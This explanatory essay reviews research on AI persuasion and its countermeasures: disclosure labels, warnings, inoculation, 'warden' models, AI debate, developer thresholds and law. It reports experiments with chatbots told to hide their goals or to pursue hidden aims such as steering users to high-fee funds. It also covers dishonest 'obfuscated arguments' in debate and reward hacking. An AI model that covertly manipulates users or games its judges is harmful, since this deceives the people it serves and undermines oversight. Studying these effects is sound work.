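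Some research seems to contradict this, but much of it measured what people thought of a message rather than whether it changed their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field, describes experiments in which people rated a source as less competent, or an argument as less persuasive, once they knew AI was behind it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. Low ratings don't guarantee resistance, since people in the experiments on moral advice rated the useless version of AdviceAI very poorly and then still followed its next recommendation.

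### Telling people what the chatbot wants

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two kinds of disclosure in live conversations. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that had been given the fact-heavy prompt from the levers study and argued for a policy. The researchers chose 60 issues on which AI had been fairly persuasive before.

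| What participants saw | Average change toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label and a banner saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label added almost no new information, because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group knew they had talked with an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30 percent falsely remembered one. A label may be more useful on a post in a news feed, where readers often can't tell who or what wrote it.

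The third group saw a card quoting the stance the chatbot would argue for, its method and its orders to hide its goal. The card's effect fits the theory of filtered evidence, but the experiment can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's goal from the effect of learning that it had been told to hide that goal. People who saw the card rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, though they were not clearly angrier.

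A general warning may work about as well as a more specific one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced opinion change by 48 percent (interval 37 to 59). In the second experiment, also telling people which position the AI would argue for made no clear difference. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

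The size of the reduction is less certain than the interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined their results in points instead of percentages, the warnings lowered opinion change by 2.1 points. People who received no warning moved 8.4 points on average, so the reduction would be about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so neither figure is conclusive. The earlier labels on sponsored books and warnings about microtargeting were less clearly effective.

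A warning can also reduce persuasion without improving judgment. Suppose a warning had halved both effects in the first conspiracy experiment. The misleading chatbot would have raised belief by 6.8 points instead of 13.6, and the truthful one would have lowered it by about 6 instead of 12. People would have been misled less but also corrected less. Orchinik and Rand found no clear drop in general trust in AI but did not test whether warned people still accepted good arguments for true claims.

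### Preparing people in advance

Inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of manipulation so they can resist full-strength manipulation later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that ran 90-second videos as YouTube ads, which about 5.4 million users saw. The videos showed weak examples of tricks such as scapegoating and false choices.

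The evidence from other media is fairly encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation made them better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, people who had practiced spotting emotional manipulation recognized it more often but were no better at telling true from false unless researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

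Most of these experiments used fixed content such as posts rather than conversations. The most persuasive chatbots also rely on large numbers of factual claims, so a lesson about scapegoating and emotional language would not cover most of what they do.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught people how language models are trained rather than which persuasion tactics they use. Participants played the part of a model in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and choosing the replies that a reward model would score highest. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or recommended a hotel.

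Among the 274 participants, the game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. If half of the comparison group had been persuaded, about 37 percent of the players would have been. The interval around the estimated reduction runs from 4 to 65 percent, so the true benefit could be very small. The charity chatbot also succeeded less often, which suggests that the game may have made people harder to persuade even for a good cause.

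### A second AI that advises the listener

A listener could also have an AI of her own. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a "warden" that reads the conversation as it happens:

1. The first AI sends the person a message.
2. The warden reads the conversation and either sends the person private advice or stays silent.
3. The person replies, and at the end makes a decision.

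The warden cannot block anything, so the listener still decides. In the experiment, 120 people each went through four situations, such as choosing an investment fund or deciding which files a coding assistant could open. In two of them, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker fee. The AI achieved its hidden goal 65 percent of the time without a warden and 30 percent with one, even though the warden was a weaker model than the persuader.

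The warden also made people warier of honest AI, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. When people were choosing whom to hire, the warden often misclassified an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the choice.

Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common hidden goals are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations involve one. A warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. If preventing a bad decision matters as much as spoiling a good one, the warden is worth using only when more than about 20 percent of conversations involve a hidden goal. If preventing a bad decision matters ten times as much, the threshold falls to about 2 percent.

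That calculation makes the warden look somewhat worse than it should, because some of the "spoiled" decisions were sensible compromises. People who refused to give the honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to send it only the files it needed.

A warden is a modest version of Wei Dai's filter. It worked where participants had a stated task and the facts they needed to judge it. A resident who hears seven true facts in favor of closing the main street may need a warden with access to the thirteen facts she didn't hear. She must also trust whoever supplies the warden, since one built to serve a hidden goal would itself be a persuasion tool.

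### Equal tools for both sides

In a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo doubted that the truth would prevail if every side had persuasive software. But he added that people might be able to make that happen in some domains "by setting the rules of the debate."

The earlier invented example shows why rules are needed. With tools that make a convincing case for 90 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones, a listener who trusted convincing cases was right 55 percent of the time. Now suppose two sides make opposite claims, one of which is true, and she hears a separate case for each:

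- Only the true side is convincing 18 percent of the time.
- Only the false side is convincing 8 percent of the time.
- Both or neither are convincing the other 74 percent of the time, and she has to guess.

She is right 18 + 37 = 55 percent of the time, as before. Giving both sides a tool has not helped her, because she still judges only whether each speech sounds good. She gains something if each side can show her what is wrong with the other's case.

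### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game, built on this idea, for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, in which each can attack what the other has said.
4. A judge, who may know much less than they do, reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
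5. Training rewards the winner, and the loser loses as much as the winner gains.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this holds, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth convincingly.

Debate between two AI systems can make a large claim easy to check by narrowing the disagreement. Suppose one system's answer is that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. It must also give the number below 500,000. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opposing system picks out that half. After about 20 steps, the only remaining dispute is whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without counting all the primes.

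In mathematical terms, a lone speaker can prove a claim *q* to a judge *H* if there is some argument *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts. With an opponent, the test becomes

there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts.

Each further round of debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the kind of question the judge can settle. With perfect play and enough rounds, a judge with limited computing power could settle every question in a class called PSPACE, which includes the question of who wins any board game of limited length. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and people are not reliable algorithms.

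The central claim can fail when the debater with the wrong answer builds a chain of reasoning so long and complicated that its opponent can find no short rebuttal. Barnes and Paul Christiano described these "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

### How accurate the judges were

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes early experiments in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges answer questions about a text.

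*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results with three rounds of debate. The debaters could read a science fiction story, and the judges had to answer a question about it without seeing it. The researchers compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

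| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the AI systems more persuasive and used language models as judges. The judges became more accurate when they heard a debate, because greater skill helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side, but less accurate when they heard a single adviser. A campaign chatbot talking privately with a voter is much closer to the single adviser, so this result supports concern about persuasion tools as well as hope for debate.

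Those debaters had a large advantage over most advocates because they could quote a text the judge had never seen, and software confirmed that each quotation was real. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their questions were about little-known science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life", and about half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic.

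Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41 to 58 percent, while a single adviser had no clear effect. The improvement is real, but guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50 percent accuracy. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is small enough that chance could explain why the judges finished above 50 percent. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on those questions rose from 51 to 58 percent, but chance could explain that gain. When groups voted on the answer, with some votes counting more than others, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent.

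Debate helped AI judges less consistently. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate might therefore help a person who takes the time to read it, but it is a less reliable basis for an automatic filter that decides which arguments she sees.

### What a public argument lacks

A staged debate favors the truth in several ways that social media and campaigns don't. The judge hears both sides at equal length. Khan and colleagues limited each exchange to 900 words in total, which prevents either side from winning by making the most claims. The debaters are equally skilled, and each can answer the other before the judge decides.

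Judges can also be told what to ignore. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train AI systems on mathematics. The judge was told to disregard persuasive language and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it. Voters don't have to follow any such rule, and a campaign can count on persuasive language to sway some of them.

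A town council could apply some of these rules to the vote on closing the main street. It might put a chatbot for each side on its website, with equal space and a link to the source of every fact. The chatbot against closure could strengthen its case with the ten facts that the other left out. But residents would have to visit the site and read both sides, while the closure campaign could still text them directly. Debate also works best when something can settle the final disagreement. The two sides could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether quiet streets matter more than easy parking.

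### Developers' thresholds and tests

AI companies disagree about whether the risk of persuasion should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The highest level of persuasion risk was close to what Wei Dai fears, a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored too high with safeguards in place.

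The April 2025 revision dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of influence operations. These measures apply mainly to how people use a model after its release. The texting agents of 2026 also show that one company's usage policy can't keep language models out of politics.

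In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Persuading one person of something false would fall far short of that, as would slightly shifting many people's opinions, unless severe harm was likely to follow from the shift.

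A threshold is useful only if someone can measure whether a model has crossed it. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute described five ways to do so in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025). Researchers can:

- count how often a model refuses to influence people
- let it talk with a simulated user
- have experts try to make it misbehave
- study records of real use
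- run randomized experiments with people.

Gausen said that most evaluators use the first two methods because they take few enough resources to repeat often. But these methods measure only what the model writes. How much the model influences someone also depends on who they are, what they already think and how long they use it.

The institute's experiments have involved nearly 100,000 people. In one, 3,500 people used AI systems for a month, and the researchers varied how strongly each system acted like a friend. People came to want the AI's company more but enjoyed it less, and they grew most attached to a system that was only moderately friendly. Emotional conversations improved their mood briefly but brought no lasting benefit. This supports the part of Barnes's companion scenario in which people grow attached to the AI, but Gausen did not say whether the companions changed anyone's opinions.

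### What the law requires

In 2023, *Artificial Influence* considered bans, identification of AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be airtight. Lawmakers have since adopted versions of some of these measures. None of the four rules below specifically addresses the use of AI to argue well for a false conclusion.

| Rule | Applies since | What it requires | Arguing well for a false conclusion |
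|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Banned only if all of these conditions are met |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking with an AI | Allowed if users know |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | October 2025 | Political advertisements must be marked as such and name their sponsor | Allowed if marked; the regulation does not govern chatbots |
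| California's bot law | July 2019 | Nobody may deceive people online by hiding that a bot is a bot in order to influence their vote | Allowed if the bot says what it is |

The ban on manipulation goes furthest. A chatbot that used invented studies to persuade a diabetic to stop taking insulin would plausibly break it, but one that gave a resident seven true facts about the main street probably would not. A court might call the second chatbot deceptive if it posed as a neutral assistant, but closing a street to cars is hard to describe as significant harm.

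Proof would be difficult even in a more serious case. A regulator would have to show that the technique impaired someone's ability to decide, and that the person would otherwise have decided differently. Experiments establish only average effects, and nobody can rerun one person's conversation without the deception.

American rules are narrower. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that Congress considered two labeling bills in 2023 and passed neither. Many states restrict election deepfakes (fake images, recordings or videos of real people), but a texting agent can work without them. Wisconsin's "virtual assistant" made the kind of disclosure California's law requires just by using that name.

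A law against arguing for false conclusions would require officials to decide which conclusions are false, even during elections in which they or their allies are running. Disclosure avoids that problem because a regulator can compare what a campaign told voters about its chatbot with the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest applying the principle behind the advertising regulation to chatbots, so that users learn what a chatbot is meant to do and on whose behalf. They want the disclosure to be binding and open to audit because a campaign could otherwise mislead users about its aims.

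The rule would mostly hurt honest campaigns. In the experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties against it. A covert operator would ignore the rule, and its chatbot would keep its full effect until someone discovered who was running it.
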